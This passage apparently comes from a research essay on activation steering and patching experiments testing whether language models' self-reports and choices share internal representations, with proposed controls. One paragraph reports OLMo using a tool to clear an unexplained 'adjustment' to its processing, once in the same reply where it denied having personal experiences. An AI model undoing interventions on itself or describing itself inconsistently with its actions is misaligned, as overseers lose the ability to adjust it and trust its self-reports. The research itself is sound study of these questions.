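A result about self-report should depend on whose state the patch transfers. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the conversations so that someone called Maya visited the zones, then steered the passages about her visits. In the three models tested, this affected the model's own choice 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as much as steering passages about the model's own visits. Other wordings of the question gave ratios between 0.64 and 1.22, and in no model did steering its own visits consistently have the larger effect. When both visitors appeared in one conversation, steering the model's own visits had a somewhat larger effect, with ratios for Maya of 0.88 and 0.80 in the two models tested. Steering changed the models' own choices no more than it changed their predictions of what Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose.

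Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mostly becomes a property of the zone, available to whoever is choosing. Similarly, a statement such as "It is important to me to be in charge" might set a variable for how desirable control is in general, and a remark by Maya might set the same variable. The cross-context design therefore needs one more control, a donor prompt in which another person states the value. If patching from this prompt shifts the model's choice as much as patching from the model's own statement, statements and decisions may well share a variable, but that variable would represent how desirable control is rather than what the model reports about itself.

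In a separate experiment, OLMo's behaviour didn't match its self-descriptions. The researchers gave it a tool for clearing an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It used the tool on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 7 percent under random directions and 4 to 5 percent under positive steering. In one conversation, it called the tool in the same reply in which it denied having personal experiences. This experiment didn't hold the text fixed, so the model may have been reacting to the tone of its own earlier replies.

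The zone experiments don't test whether statements and decisions share a representation, because the researchers injected the state by steering and the choices were between meaningless labels. But the fixed-text method would work well with patching. A researcher could record the Power component from pro-Power and contra-Power statements and insert each one while the model reads the description of one budget plan. The patch would end before the model chose, and the model would see the same text each time. If the two patches led to different choices, neither the wording of the decision prompt nor a rating left in the conversation could explain the difference.
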